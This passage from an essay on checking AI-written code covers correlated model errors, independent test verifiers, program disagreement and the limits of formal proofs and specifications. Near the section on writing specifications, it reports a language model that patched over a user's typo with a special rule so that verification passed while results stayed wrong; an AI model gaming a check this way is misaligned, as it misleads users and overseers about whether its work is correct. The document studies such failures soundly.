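Voting among many models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote didn't always select it.

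*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

Quizzes and forecasts are only indirect evidence about code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, in which each request built on the agent's earlier code. All ten agents failed the same 16% of the chains on the first attempt, and all ten completed another 16%. If the agents' failures were independent, we would expect such a result on fewer than one chain. This shows that the agents found the same work difficult, but not that they made the same mistakes.

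Cuadron and Gupta also had the ten models review finished implementations, half of which were wrong. The reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. A second model's review of the code is therefore a poor substitute for a test with a reliable expected value.

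### A verifier with a fresh context

Sion and April measured what independence adds to the tests themselves. They used three small Python services: one for documents and payments, one for booking rooms, and one for lending equipment. Each had a reference implementation and a written specification with ten requirements. They wrote the first service and had two models outside the study write the others.

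For each service, Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the specification and a few basic tests, then wrote a program and its own tests. A verifier in a fresh context wrote further tests. In some conditions it saw only the specification, and in others it also saw the program. The researchers scored each suite by running it on 46 faulty versions of the reference implementations, each with one deliberate error that the basic tests missed. They ran every service five times.

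| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected | Tests with a false oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification and code | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification first and code later | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5, specification first and code later | 85.1% | 2.3% |

A false oracle here is a test that wrongly rejects the reference implementation. The researchers excluded such tests when they counted detected faults.

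The builder's program was correct in all 15 runs, so the study observed incomplete tests but no shared misreading. For example, the payment service accepts a key that identifies a payment, so that a repeated request doesn't charge the customer twice. The specification ties this key to the user, not to the login session. The builder implemented this rule correctly in every run but never tested it. Its tests always missed a fault that broke this rule, and they always missed a similar fault. The verifier that read the specification first and the code later detected these faults in 6 of 10 cases.

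The good results of the verifiers that read the code are also limited evidence, because that code was correct. A verifier reading a backwards `prune` might adopt its mistake, as models given buggy code sometimes did in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*.

Independence also does not explain all of the improvement from 85.1% to 95.4%. The verifier used about 126,000 extra tokens per run and, unlike the builder, could add tests after seeing mutants that its suite had missed. The gain was also uneven. It reached 15 points for room booking, but every suite by the builder or the same-model verifier detected 93.3% of the faults in equipment lending.

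GPT-5.5's tests detected no more faults than the builder's own. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so they caution that GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task and that a different model of equal ability might have helped. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) warns that the software running such comparisons can treat two models unequally even when no model judges the results.

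Sion and April's own software called every test without arguments, so tests that needed arguments failed on every program. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests they had counted as invalid. They discovered it because a builder refused to change its correct code and explained why the tests were failing. When they ran those tests properly, the conclusions stayed the same.

Even rare false oracles can block many correct programs if a single failing test stops a release. After the correction, such a rule would have stopped 8 of the 15 correct programs under the most thorough same-model verifier. Most of the false oracles required behaviour that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords with characters that the system couldn't encode.

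Verifiers that began with the specification were also better at noticing such gaps. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in the documents service. In four of five runs, the verifier that never saw the code asked about one of them, whether case should also be ignored beyond the basic Latin alphabet. Neither the builder nor the verifier that had the code from the start ever asked. But GPT-5.5 also began with the specification and never asked, so hiding the code doesn't guarantee that an author will notice an ambiguity.

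*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence that a test author's ability can matter more than its independence. In the study, four models repaired code that had stopped working properly after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite. Before starting the repair, each model wrote its own test inputs from the requirement and the release note. GPT-5.6 Luna, as an independent author, also wrote a set from the same kind of prompt. The expected outputs came from running the original program on the version from before the update.

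| Model that made the repairs | Wrong repairs that passed its own tests | Wrong repairs that passed Luna's independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.0% | 17.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33.9% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 32.6% | 5.4% |

Luna's tests did well on its own repairs and on other models' repairs. In a wider comparison, tests were no worse at catching wrong repairs when the same model had written both the tests and the repairs.

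But this experiment removes the problem of shared expected values, because the models chose only the inputs. A capable author can choose good inputs and still misjudge what the program should do with them. When Chen and colleagues also relied on Luna to say where the old output should still apply, 15.7% of all possible wrong repairs passed, up from 7.0%, because Luna had often ruled out the inputs that would reveal the change.

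### Expected values from the requirement alone

An author who can't see the code has to work out the expected values from the request. The 2026 experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues showed that such tests detect more faults, but not how often their expected values are right.

Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, looked at this directly, with ten real bugs from one Java library. For each bug, they compared the faulty code with its fix and wrote a plain-language requirement describing the correct behaviour. Five models then wrote code to calculate the expected result. They saw the requirement and the method's name and inputs, but no source code or examples. Ma and Eisty compared the models' answers with a reference oracle they had written by hand:

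| Model | Average agreement with the reference oracle |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.9% |
| Llama-3 | 87.0% |
| Qwen-3 | 83.8% |
| Gemma-3n | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.2% |

Some bugs were much harder than others. Every model got the time-zone case completely right, but none did well on a case that required choosing a number type by counting digits. Four of the five models agreed more closely with the reference oracle than with the library's actual behaviour, as one would hope from an author who hasn't seen the code.

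Even the human oracle matched the library on only 95.8% of the test cases, although the people who wrote it had studied the fix. Careful readers can apparently still disagree about what a plain-language requirement means.

Ten bugs from one library are too few to estimate a general error rate, and current models would probably do better than the ones tested. The requirements may also have been unusually helpful, because Ma and Eisty already knew which behaviour mattered when they wrote them. A user who asks for a new function usually doesn't know where the agent will go wrong.

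### Disagreement between programs

One can also look for errors without expected values by generating several programs for the same request and running them on the same inputs. If the request allows only one correct output for each input and two programs give different outputs, at least one program must be wrong.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into an inequality. Let *E* be the probability that a generated program gives the wrong output on a randomly chosen input, and *I* the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs. Two programs can differ only if at least one is wrong, and the probability of that is at most *E* + *E*. Therefore:

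*I* ≤ 2*E*

Frequent disagreement proves that errors are common, but *I* = 0 is compatible with any value of *E*. Suppose a model writes the backwards `prune` with probability *q* and the correct one otherwise. On a non-empty log, *E* = *q* and *I* = 2*q*(1 − *q*):

| Programs that are backwards | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 100% | 0% |

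The disagreement is the same whether 20% or 80% of the programs are backwards, so you can't use it to tell which version to keep. If the model always misreads the request, there is no disagreement.

Valentin and colleagues tested the method with 16 models on two sets of short Python exercises, MBPP and HumanEval. For each exercise, a model wrote ten programs, which the researchers compared on 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement between the programs revealed 69% of the MBPP exercises on which the model made errors, and 66% of those in HumanEval. When all ten programs agreed, they were wrong less often, but their output was still wrong on an average of 19% of the inputs for MBPP and 5% for HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% across all exercises.

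The method worked better when the programs were more varied. Making GPT-4o choose its words more randomly increased detection on MBPP from 54% to 81%. Comparing programs is much less useful when an agent deliberately writes the same logic twice, as Luu's agents often did.

The inequality assumes that each request has one correct answer. When a request is ambiguous, as in Lahiri's example of removing duplicates, two programs can each follow a reasonable reading and still differ, and only the user can say which is right. The disagreement is still useful because it exposes the ambiguity before anyone relies on the code.

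## What a proof of correctness establishes

Comparing programs, like testing, gives evidence only about the inputs that were run. *Formal verification* can cover every allowed input because it analyses the code mathematically instead of running it. It is the strongest available check that a program meets its specification. But an agent that misread the request can write the same misreading into the specification.

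### How formal verification works

A formal specification of a function usually has two parts, like the contracts that Luu's agents wrote for Verus. The *precondition* (`requires`) is what the code may assume when it starts, and the *postcondition* (`ensures`) is what it must guarantee when it finishes. Vojdani (2026), in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, gives a small example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

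```dafny
method AbsExact(i: int32) returns (r: int32)
  requires i != -0x8000_0000
  ensures 0 <= r
```

The method returns the absolute value of a 32-bit integer. The precondition excludes −2,147,483,648, which has no positive counterpart because the largest 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647. The postcondition is that the result is never negative.

A proof is a chain of logical steps that leads from the precondition and the code to the postcondition. A *proof checker* accepts the proof only if each step follows from what came before. Dafny also searches for most of the steps itself, while Lean leaves more of that work to a person or an AI model.

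The steps refer to the input by name, as in school algebra, so one proof covers every value that the precondition allows. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, illustrate the advantage with a fault that affects one random input in 10,000. The probability that 1,000 random tests all miss it is

(1 − 0.0001)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.905

If the fault violates the specification, no valid proof exists, however rare the fault is.

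A failed attempt at a proof doesn't show that the program is wrong, since a proof may exist but be hard to find. One way to show that the program is wrong is to find a *counterexample*, an allowed input on which it violates its postcondition.

### A proof of the backwards `prune`

Suppose the agent has again taken "entries older than the cutoff" to describe what `prune` should return, and the user asks for a proof as well as tests. From its reading, the agent writes the postcondition "the result is exactly the entries dated before the cutoff". In Dafny, the whole thing might look like this:

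```dafny
method Prune(entries: seq<Entry>, cutoff: int)
  returns (kept: seq<Entry>)
  ensures forall e :: e in kept <==> e in entries && e.day < cutoff
{
  kept := [];
  for i := 0 to |entries|
    invariant forall e ::
      e in kept <==> e in entries[..i] && e.day < cutoff
  {
    if entries[i].day < cutoff {
      kept := kept + [entries[i]];
    }
  }
}
```

The postcondition means that an entry is in the result if and only if it is in the log and its day is before the cutoff. It does not specify the order of the entries or the number of copies, and specifying those would take another line. There is no precondition, because `prune` should work on any log.

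The `invariant` is a statement that must hold before the loop starts and after every pass through it. Here it is the postcondition restricted to the first *i* entries, written `entries[..i]`. The proof has three parts:

1. Before the loop, *i* is 0 and `kept` is empty. No entry is in `kept` and none is among the first 0 entries, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose the invariant holds for the first *i* entries, and the loop reaches the next one. If its day is before the cutoff, the code adds it to `kept`, as the invariant requires. If not, the code leaves `kept` alone, and the invariant requires that too.
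3. After the last pass, *i* equals the length of the log, so the first *i* entries are the whole log and the invariant has become the postcondition.

The proof is valid for every log and every cutoff, but the program does the opposite of what the user asked. The three parts require only that the code and the specification use the same comparison sign, so changing `<` to `>=` throughout gives an equally valid proof of the correct program.

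If the postcondition has the correct comparison and the code has it reversed, the proof fails. Suppose a log has a single entry, from day 7, and the cutoff is day 8. The code keeps the entry, but the postcondition requires its removal, so no valid proof exists.

| | Postcondition with `e.day >= cutoff` | Postcondition with `e.day < cutoff` |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct program** | provable | has a counterexample |
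| **Backwards program** | has a counterexample | provable |

If an agent understood the request and wrote the postcondition from it, the verifier would therefore catch a wrong sign in the code. It would also catch `>` typed instead of `>=`, a fault that tests miss if no entry falls on the cutoff day. But if both the code and the postcondition are backwards, the verifier will reject a colleague's correction to the code, just as a fault-enforcing test would.

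### The argument premise by premise

Let *P* be the program, *S* its formal specification, and *M* the assumptions about the conditions in which it runs. The general argument is:

1. A proof establishes that *P* meets *S* whenever *M* holds.
2. A person or an agent wrote *S* from a reading of the intent.
3. The checker receives *P*, *S*, *M* and the proof. No step of the proof refers to the intent.
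4. The checker's verdict therefore can't depend on whether *S* matches the intent.
5. If *S* contains the same mistake as *P*, then *P* really does meet *S*, and the checker is right to accept a proof of it.

The fourth step follows because a second user could need a function that selects old log entries to copy into an archive, and the backwards `prune` does exactly that. The code, the specification and the proof are the same for both users, so the checker must return the same result for both, even though the program is wrong for the first user.

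Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, express the problem with sets. Let *U* be the set of programs that the user would accept, and ⟦*s*⟧ the set of programs that satisfy a specification *s*. A verifier can test whether a program is in ⟦*s*⟧. Nothing can directly test whether it is in *U*, because only the user knows the intent, and in the setting they consider, the user can't read the programs. Councilman and colleagues assume that the specification may leave things out but doesn't exclude anything the user wants:

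⟦*s*⟧ ⊇ *U*

This assumption fails for the backwards postcondition. Every program in ⟦*s*⟧ returns the old entries, so the two sets share no members, and any program that passes verification is wrong.

The argument is conditional, so it doesn't show that proofs are useless or that specifications often share the code's mistakes. The second premise allows for a specification written by the user, taken from a published standard, or checked by someone who knows what the program is for, and a backwards program can't be proved correct against such a specification. But even a correct specification doesn't rule out pointless changes. An agent can prove that `prune` returns an empty list when it receives `None`, even if nothing ever passes it `None`.

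### Smith's "relative consistency"

Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness*, prepared for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, that a proof shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

One of Smith's examples is a program that splits a number *C* into two factors. The specification requires numbers *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*, and the programmer proves that the program meets it. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. The proof is valid, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1 in the specification. After adding that condition, the programmer might get −1 and −14, which satisfies the new specification but still isn't the intended result.

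Nancy Leveson, who had earlier tested with John Knight whether separately written programs fail independently, took a similar view in a column that egdaylight quotes. She wrote that formal verification shows only that two formal models are consistent with each other, and that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. The quoted passage includes no figures, but if she is right, proofs do not address the main source of these accidents.

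Smith's opening case involves a different kind of mistake. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Officials assessing the threat doubted it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. The designers hadn't thought of the moon, so a formal specification would probably have omitted it too, and a proof that the program met that specification would not have revealed the mistake.

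### From the specification to the world

The moon-rise case shows that a program can meet its specification and still fail because of something outside the computer. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) distinguishes a *requirement*, which describes what the customer wants to happen in the world, from a specification, which describes only what the machine does at its interface with the world. To show that meeting the specification will satisfy the requirement, one also needs facts about the world.

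Their example is a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that nobody enters without paying, so the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins. The software can only detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and lock or unlock it; it can't detect an entry or make anyone insert a coin. Keeping out people who haven't paid therefore depends on facts about the turnstile, such as that a visitor has to push before entering and that nobody can push a locked barrier.

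After a push, the mechanism takes at least 750 milliseconds to let the visitor through, and at least another 10 before the next visitor can push. The software therefore has 760 milliseconds after the last paid push to lock the barrier. If wear cuts the delay to 500 milliseconds, a visitor could get in free even though the software still meets its specification.

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, write this relationship as the Zave–Jackson validation formula:

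*D*, *S* ⊢ *R*

A proof of correctness establishes that the program *P* meets its specification *S*. To conclude that *P* will bring about the requirement *R*, one must also show that *R* follows logically from *S* together with the domain assumptions *D*, and *D* must be true.

Godfrey and colleagues apply the formula to an aircraft that overshot a runway because its software wouldn't let the pilot engage reverse thrust:

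- *R*: the pilot can engage reverse thrust exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- *D*<sub>1</sub>: the aircraft is moving on the runway exactly when its wheels are turning.
- *D*<sub>2</sub>: the sensors give pulses exactly when the wheels are turning.
- *S*: the software allows reverse thrust exactly when it receives pulses.

The requirement follows from the other three statements. But the runway was wet, and the aircraft slid along it without its wheels turning, so *D*<sub>1</sub> was false. A proof that the software met *S* would still have been valid.

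`prune` also relies on such assumptions. The user wants to keep recent entries, but the correct postcondition guarantees this only if day numbers increase over time. If the log records each entry's age in days, a verified `prune` with `e.day >= cutoff` keeps the oldest entries and deletes the newest.

### The gap a proof closes and the gaps it leaves

Krentsel and colleagues use these observations to define three gaps. The *evaluation gap* exists when a check accepts a program that violates the written requirements under the assumed conditions. The *requirement gap* is the difference between the written requirements and the intent, and the *model gap* is the difference between the assumed conditions and the real ones.

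| Gap | Example with `prune` | Does a sound proof close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation gap | The code has `>` where the specification has `>=`, and no test uses an entry on the cutoff day | yes |
| Requirement gap | The specification keeps the old entries, and the user wants the recent ones | no |
| Model gap | The specification assumes dates, and the log stores ages | no |

Closing the evaluation gap still requires a sound checker. Kleppmann (discussed below) considers the risk of an unsound one small because a checker is a short program that people can verify separately.

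Vojdani demonstrates a model gap with an absolute-value method. Dafny's ordinary `int` type has no largest value, so a version of the method that uses it needs no precondition. Vojdani proved that version correct, then compared it with a Java implementation on 1,000 inputs. The two disagreed only on −2,147,483,648, for which Java returned the same negative number. The proof was valid for unlimited integers, but Java's `int` is limited to 32 bits.

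Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in general, nobody can certify that the requirement gap and the model gap are closed. People find it easier to judge a particular behaviour than to state the rule behind their judgment, and they often discover what they want only by using the program. A proof within a model of the world also can't establish that the model includes everything relevant, however detailed the model is.

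They allow an exception for narrowly bounded tasks. Suppose an 8-bit adder only has to output (*x* + *y*) mod 256 for every pair of inputs. The specification can state this exactly, and the model can include all 65,536 pairs, so both gaps close for that property. Timing and power consumption would need their own specifications.

This exception matters for backwards changes. Nobody can certify that a specification of `prune` captures everything the user wants, but the user can easily confirm that it requires `prune` to keep the recent entries. The general result therefore doesn't justify leaving the direction of a comparison unchecked.

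### Bugs that tests missed

The most direct argument for proofs is that they catch faults good test suites miss. Amrollahi and colleagues examined six bugs from SWE-bench that developers had merged and later fixed, two each from SymPy, scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and astropy (an astronomy library). The faulty code had passed its project's tests in all six cases. For each bug, the researchers wrote a Lean specification from the GitHub issue that reported it. The fixed code satisfied the specification, while a counterexample showed that the faulty code violated it.

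One of the SymPy functions was supposed to generate *derangements*, which are rearrangements of a list that leave nothing in its original position. The function compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself, which made no difference if the list was already sorted. But given the list [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0] as a derangement, even though nothing had moved, because [1, 0] differs from the sorted copy [0, 1] in both positions.

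To find the fault, a tester would have had to think of trying an unsorted list. A specification writer only had to define a derangement, and any attempt to prove the faulty code against that definition would have failed. The case for proofs holds for faults of this kind, because nobody had misunderstood the word and the specification was therefore unlikely to repeat the code's mistake.

The study is weaker evidence about how often this would happen in practice. The specifications came from bug reports in which somebody had already explained what was wrong, and a single test based on the same report would also have caught each bug. The proofs concern Lean versions of the code, not the original Python. Amrollahi and colleagues chose the six examples for clarity from about twenty attempts, and they don't claim that proofs eliminate errors in specifications.

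### Properties wanted whatever the request

Some specifications don't come from the request. *Memory safety*, for example, means that a program never reads or writes memory outside the areas it is allowed to use. Almost everyone wants this, whatever the program is for, so an agent can misread the request completely and still state the property correctly.

Attempting such a proof can expose faults that tests miss. Amrollahi and colleagues mention a fault in Java's standard binary search, which calculated the midpoint between two positions as `(lo + hi) / 2`. For very large arrays, the sum exceeded the largest integer and became negative. The fault went unnoticed for nearly a decade because nobody tested with large enough arrays. Trying to prove that the midpoint always lies within the array, using Java's real integer limits, would have exposed it.

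But proving these properties can't reveal that a change is backwards. The backwards `prune` never reads outside the log, never crashes and always finishes, so a proof of all three would be valid and useful.

Even a program that never crashes isn't always what people want. In the nightly job, a crash protected the log from the unneeded guard's empty list.

### Whether a specification is easier to check

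Until recently, most programmers could ignore these questions because proofs took too much work. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the example of seL4, a verified operating system kernel. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C. Its proof was 200,000 lines long, about 23 for every line of code, and had taken 20 person-years.

Kleppmann expects AI to make verification cheap enough to become mainstream. He considers proofs an ideal task for language models, because a checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. He would have the AI prove generated code correct instead of having people review it. The main challenge would then be writing the right specification, which he thinks is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand.

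Kleppmann is right that a hallucinated proof does no harm, but a hallucinated specification can, because the checker has nothing to compare it with. He recognises that AI may lose something when it translates a request into formal language, but calls this risk manageable. How manageable it is depends largely on whether a person can spot the error.

Amrollahi and colleagues think a specification is easier to review than a test suite because it is a single explicit statement. Reviewers may disagree about whether it captures the intent, but not about what it literally means. Their six formalizations had a median length of only 28 lines.

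A specification is especially helpful if it describes the result without describing how to get there. Smith imagines a milk-delivery program whose specification is to visit every store once and drive the shortest possible distance. A reviewer can judge it without studying the route-planning code. For `prune`, this advantage nearly disappears, because the body of the original Python function and the postcondition are each one line and contain the same comparison. A reviewer who overlooks the wrong sign in the code could easily overlook it in the specification.

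*The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete formal specification of a large, messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. Proofs therefore tend to cover a well-defined core, such as a cryptographic routine, but not the surrounding code that handles databases and outside libraries.

Councilman and colleagues try to make the specification readable for people who can't program. Their system, Astrogator, works with Ansible, a language for configuring computers. It expresses the user's request in a formal language that resembles English, and the user confirms this version before the system checks the generated code. On 21 tasks, the system verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. These rates don't measure how often a user would notice a mistake in the formal request.

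### Writing the specification as a second look

Writing a specification can reveal a mistake even without a reviewer, because the author has to rethink the request in different terms. Smith, despite his criticism, granted that trying to prove a program correct often uncovers bugs. Vojdani cites Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, where work on the proofs turned up four bugs in one component. Random testing, including comparisons between the production code and a verified model, found another 21. Vojdani also found an error in his own program-analysis work by asking an AI model to prove it sound in Lean, which he had never used.

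The second look helps only if the author goes back to the request. An agent that derives the postcondition from its code will copy any mistake in the code into the postcondition, just as it would if it pasted the code's output into a test as the expected value. Even a proof attempt that exposes a problem can lead to the wrong repair.

In a case that Vojdani takes from researchers at Amazon and MIT, a user defined a sequence that starts 0, 0, 1, in which each later number is the sum of three earlier ones. The user meant the three numbers immediately before it:

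*f*(*n*) = *f*(*n* − 1) + *f*(*n* − 2) + *f*(*n* − 3)

But the user typed *n* − 4 in the last term. Verification failed because *f*(3) now depended on *f*(−1), which doesn't exist. The language model left the typo in place and added a special rule that *f*(3) = 1. Everything then passed verification, but *f*(5) came out as 3 instead of 4. The system caught the problem later, when a model translated the formal version back into plain language.

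Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, regards writing prompts as a form of requirements engineering and considers formal requirements about as hard to write as programs. He recommends that people and AI tools write the specification and the code a little at a time, attempt a proof, and correct whichever is wrong when the proof fails. He wants human judgment to remain part of this process. That judgment is necessary because a failed proof shows only that the specification and the code don't match, not which one is wrong.

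Meyer argues for proofs partly because errors accumulate, so code that is very likely to be right is not good enough for a large system. If a system has *N* modules and each is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole system is correct with probability *p<sup>N</sup>*. With 1,000 modules that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, that probability is only 37%, and with 5,000 it is less than 1%.

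The same arithmetic applies to specifications. Proofs could guarantee that all 1,000 modules meet their specifications. But if each specification had an independent 99.9% chance of matching the intent, the chance that all of them did would again be 37%. Meyer warns that hallucination is now a risk for specifications as well as code.

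## How formal specifications go wrong

A formal specification can copy a mistake from the code, such as a backwards comparison. It can also leave out part of what the user wants, be true of every program, or correctly describe one function when the bug is in another. These problems need separate names because a check that exposes one can miss the others.

### Four kinds of fault

Each specification in this table is one that somebody might write for `prune` or the job that calls it, and each has a wrong program that a verifier would accept:

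| Fault | Specification | Wrong program that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| It states the wrong thing | *e* ∈ kept ⇔ (*e* ∈ log ∧ *e*.day < cutoff) | one that keeps only the old entries |
| It says too little | *e* ∈ kept ⇒ (*e* ∈ log ∧ *e*.day ≥ cutoff) | one that always returns an empty list |
| It is vacuous | (*A* ∧ ¬*A*) ⇒ *B*, or *A* ⇒ *A* | any program |
| It covers only part of the system | *e* ∈ kept ⇔ (*e* ∈ log ∧ *e*.day ≥ cutoff), for `prune` alone | a job that gives `prune` the wrong cutoff |

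The arrow in the second specification goes only one way, so every entry `prune` keeps must be recent, but `prune` doesn't have to keep every recent entry. A version of `prune` that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list contains no old entries.

A *vacuous specification* holds whatever the program does. One cause is a contradiction in the assumptions, which can be hard to spot. Suppose the author assumes that the log isn't empty, that every day in it has at least two entries, and that the entries are in date order. If the last condition has `<` where it should have `<=`, no two entries can share a date, so no log can meet all three conditions. Any program then satisfies the contract. The other cause is a conclusion that only repeats the assumptions, as in some of the Verus contracts that Luu's agents wrote.

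In the last row, the specification of `prune` is right and the proof is valid, but the nightly job has a fault of its own:

```python
def nightly_cleanup(store, today):
    store.save(prune(store.load(), today + 30))   # should be today - 30
```

The cutoff is now 30 days in the future. No entry is that recent, so `prune` correctly returns nothing, and the job replaces the log with an empty one.

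*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang et al., 2026) distinguishes specifications that are too weak, which let faulty programs through, from incorrect ones, which reject correct programs. An incorrect specification is easier to notice, because attempts to verify a correct program against it fail. But a correct program satisfies a weak specification, as the correct `prune` satisfies the one-way version, so an agent gets a valid proof and has no reason to recheck the specification.

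### A specification that experts rated strong

Lahiri gives an example of a weak specification that got past human reviewers. GPT-4 had written a Dafny specification for a method that returns the common elements of two arrays, and experts had labelled it "strong". Its main clause was:

```dafny
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
```

The main clause requires every element of the result to appear in both arrays, and a second clause rules out duplicates. The main clause reads much like a definition of "common elements", but its implication runs only one way, so the result doesn't have to include any of the elements the arrays share. A method that always returns an empty list satisfies both clauses.

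For the arrays [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the specification accepts five results: [], [2], [3], [2, 3] and [3, 2]. The repair is to make the arrow point both ways:

```dafny
ensures forall x :: x in result <==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
```

Together with the clause about duplicates, this accepts only [2, 3] and [3, 2]. The specification is right if the user doesn't care about order and too weak if they do.

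An automated check found the missing direction. Across the evaluation, such checks also found three mislabelled specifications and two that were inconsistent because of copy-and-paste errors. The human labellers had missed all of them.

### What the lean-zip theorems cover

A much larger example is lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library in Lean. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how an AI agent wrote and verified it with minimal guidance, in an experiment by Kim Morrison of the organisation that develops Lean. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) puts the work at about 660 Claude Code sessions. The main theorem is that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, at every compression level ℓ:

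decompress(compress(*d*, ℓ)) = *d*

The first version applied only to data smaller than one gibibyte. De Moura calls the limit a by-product of how the AI built the proof. In a later version, which Lean's developers present on their site, the caller chooses the maximum output size.

This is a valuable property, because a compressor that loses data is worse than none. On its own, though, the theorem says too little. These two functions satisfy it as well:

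```python
def compress(data, level):
    return data

def decompress(data):
    return data
```

If a theorem requires only that decompressing compressed data returns the original, a compressor and decompressor that both leave their input unchanged satisfy it. They save no space and can't read zlib files. A more realistic pair might write some bits in the wrong order and read them back in the same wrong order. The two mistakes cancel, so the theorem holds, but no other program can read the files.

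De Moura argues that proofs expose hidden assumptions, whereas tests find nothing if they share the code's wrong assumptions. This holds when the compressor and decompressor assume different bit orders, because the round-trip proof fails. If both assume the same wrong bit order, the round trip still works and the proof doesn't reveal the error.

The round-trip theorem also covers only data that this compressor produced. Decompressors often read files from other programs, and some of those files are damaged or malicious. The theorem places no condition on how the decompressor handles any of them.

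The Lean version also passed zlib's existing test suite. A compressor and decompressor that return their input unchanged should fail that suite if any test compares the output with real zlib data. The agent proved round-trip theorems for two related formats, raw DEFLATE and gzip, but a do-nothing pair would satisfy those theorems too.

*Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, a page of instructions for coding agents, contains more informative theorems. It seems to come from the same project, although it doesn't name lean-zip. These theorems describe the exact bits that the compressor produces and relate them to a decoder that reads the format bit by bit. The do-nothing compressor would not satisfy them, because ordinary data isn't in that format. Other theorems show that a fast version of a function gives the same result as a simple one. These are useful because the simple version is easier to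 read, but any mistake in it carries over to the fast one.

One theorem on the page is vacuous as it stands. It concerns the spare bits that fill up the last byte of the output:

∃ content, padding: bits(compress(*d*, ℓ)) = content ++ padding ∧ length(padding) < 8

Here `++` joins two lists. The theorem lets the prover choose where the content ends, so it doesn't limit the padding to seven bits as it seems to. The prover can call the entire output "content" and leave the padding empty, so the formula holds for every possible compressor. The useful facts are in the theorems for the individual compression methods, because those theorems specify what the content is.

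#### Describing the format

A stronger approach is to write down the file format separately. Senjak (2018), in *An Implementation of Deflate in Coq*, did this for DEFLATE, using the proof assistant now named Rocq. Let *F*(*b*, *d*) mean that the bytes *b* are a valid encoding of the data *d*. One can then aim to prove two statements:

*F*(compress(*d*, ℓ), *d*)

*F*(*b*, *d*) ⇒ decompress(*b*) = *d*

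The first statement means that the compressor always produces a valid file, and the second that the decompressor reads every valid file correctly, whoever made it. The round trip follows by taking *b* to be compress(*d*, ℓ). A compressor and decompressor that do nothing fail the first statement. The proofs would not catch a mistake in *F* itself, such as one caused by misreading the published standard, but real files from other programs probably would.

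Proofs and a handful of tests can also complement each other. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decoder in Lean for Zstandard, the format that Luu's agents implemented. Part of the decoder builds a table of states. Each state stands for a symbol, such as a length or an offset, and determines which states can come next. The blogger had language models prove four properties of every table the function builds:

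1. The table has the right number of states.
2. Each symbol has as many states as its probability requires.
3. Every state leads only to states that exist.
4. For each symbol in use and each state, exactly one of the symbol's states can lead there.

Several models could do this in about 20 minutes. The four properties rule out many faults that would be hard to find by testing, but they don't fully determine the table. If you shuffle its rows, all four remain true, because none of them depends on row order. A decoder with a shuffled table would turn real Zstandard files into nonsense. The blogger also ran ordinary tests against the three sample tables in the standard, which would catch a shuffle that changed those tables.

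### Bugs that aren't specification errors

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer set a Claude agent to attack lean-zip in April 2026. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up when it learned that the code was verified. The agent then used *fuzzing*, running the program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code more than 105 million times.

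They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, a remarkable result for a compression library. But they did find two bugs.

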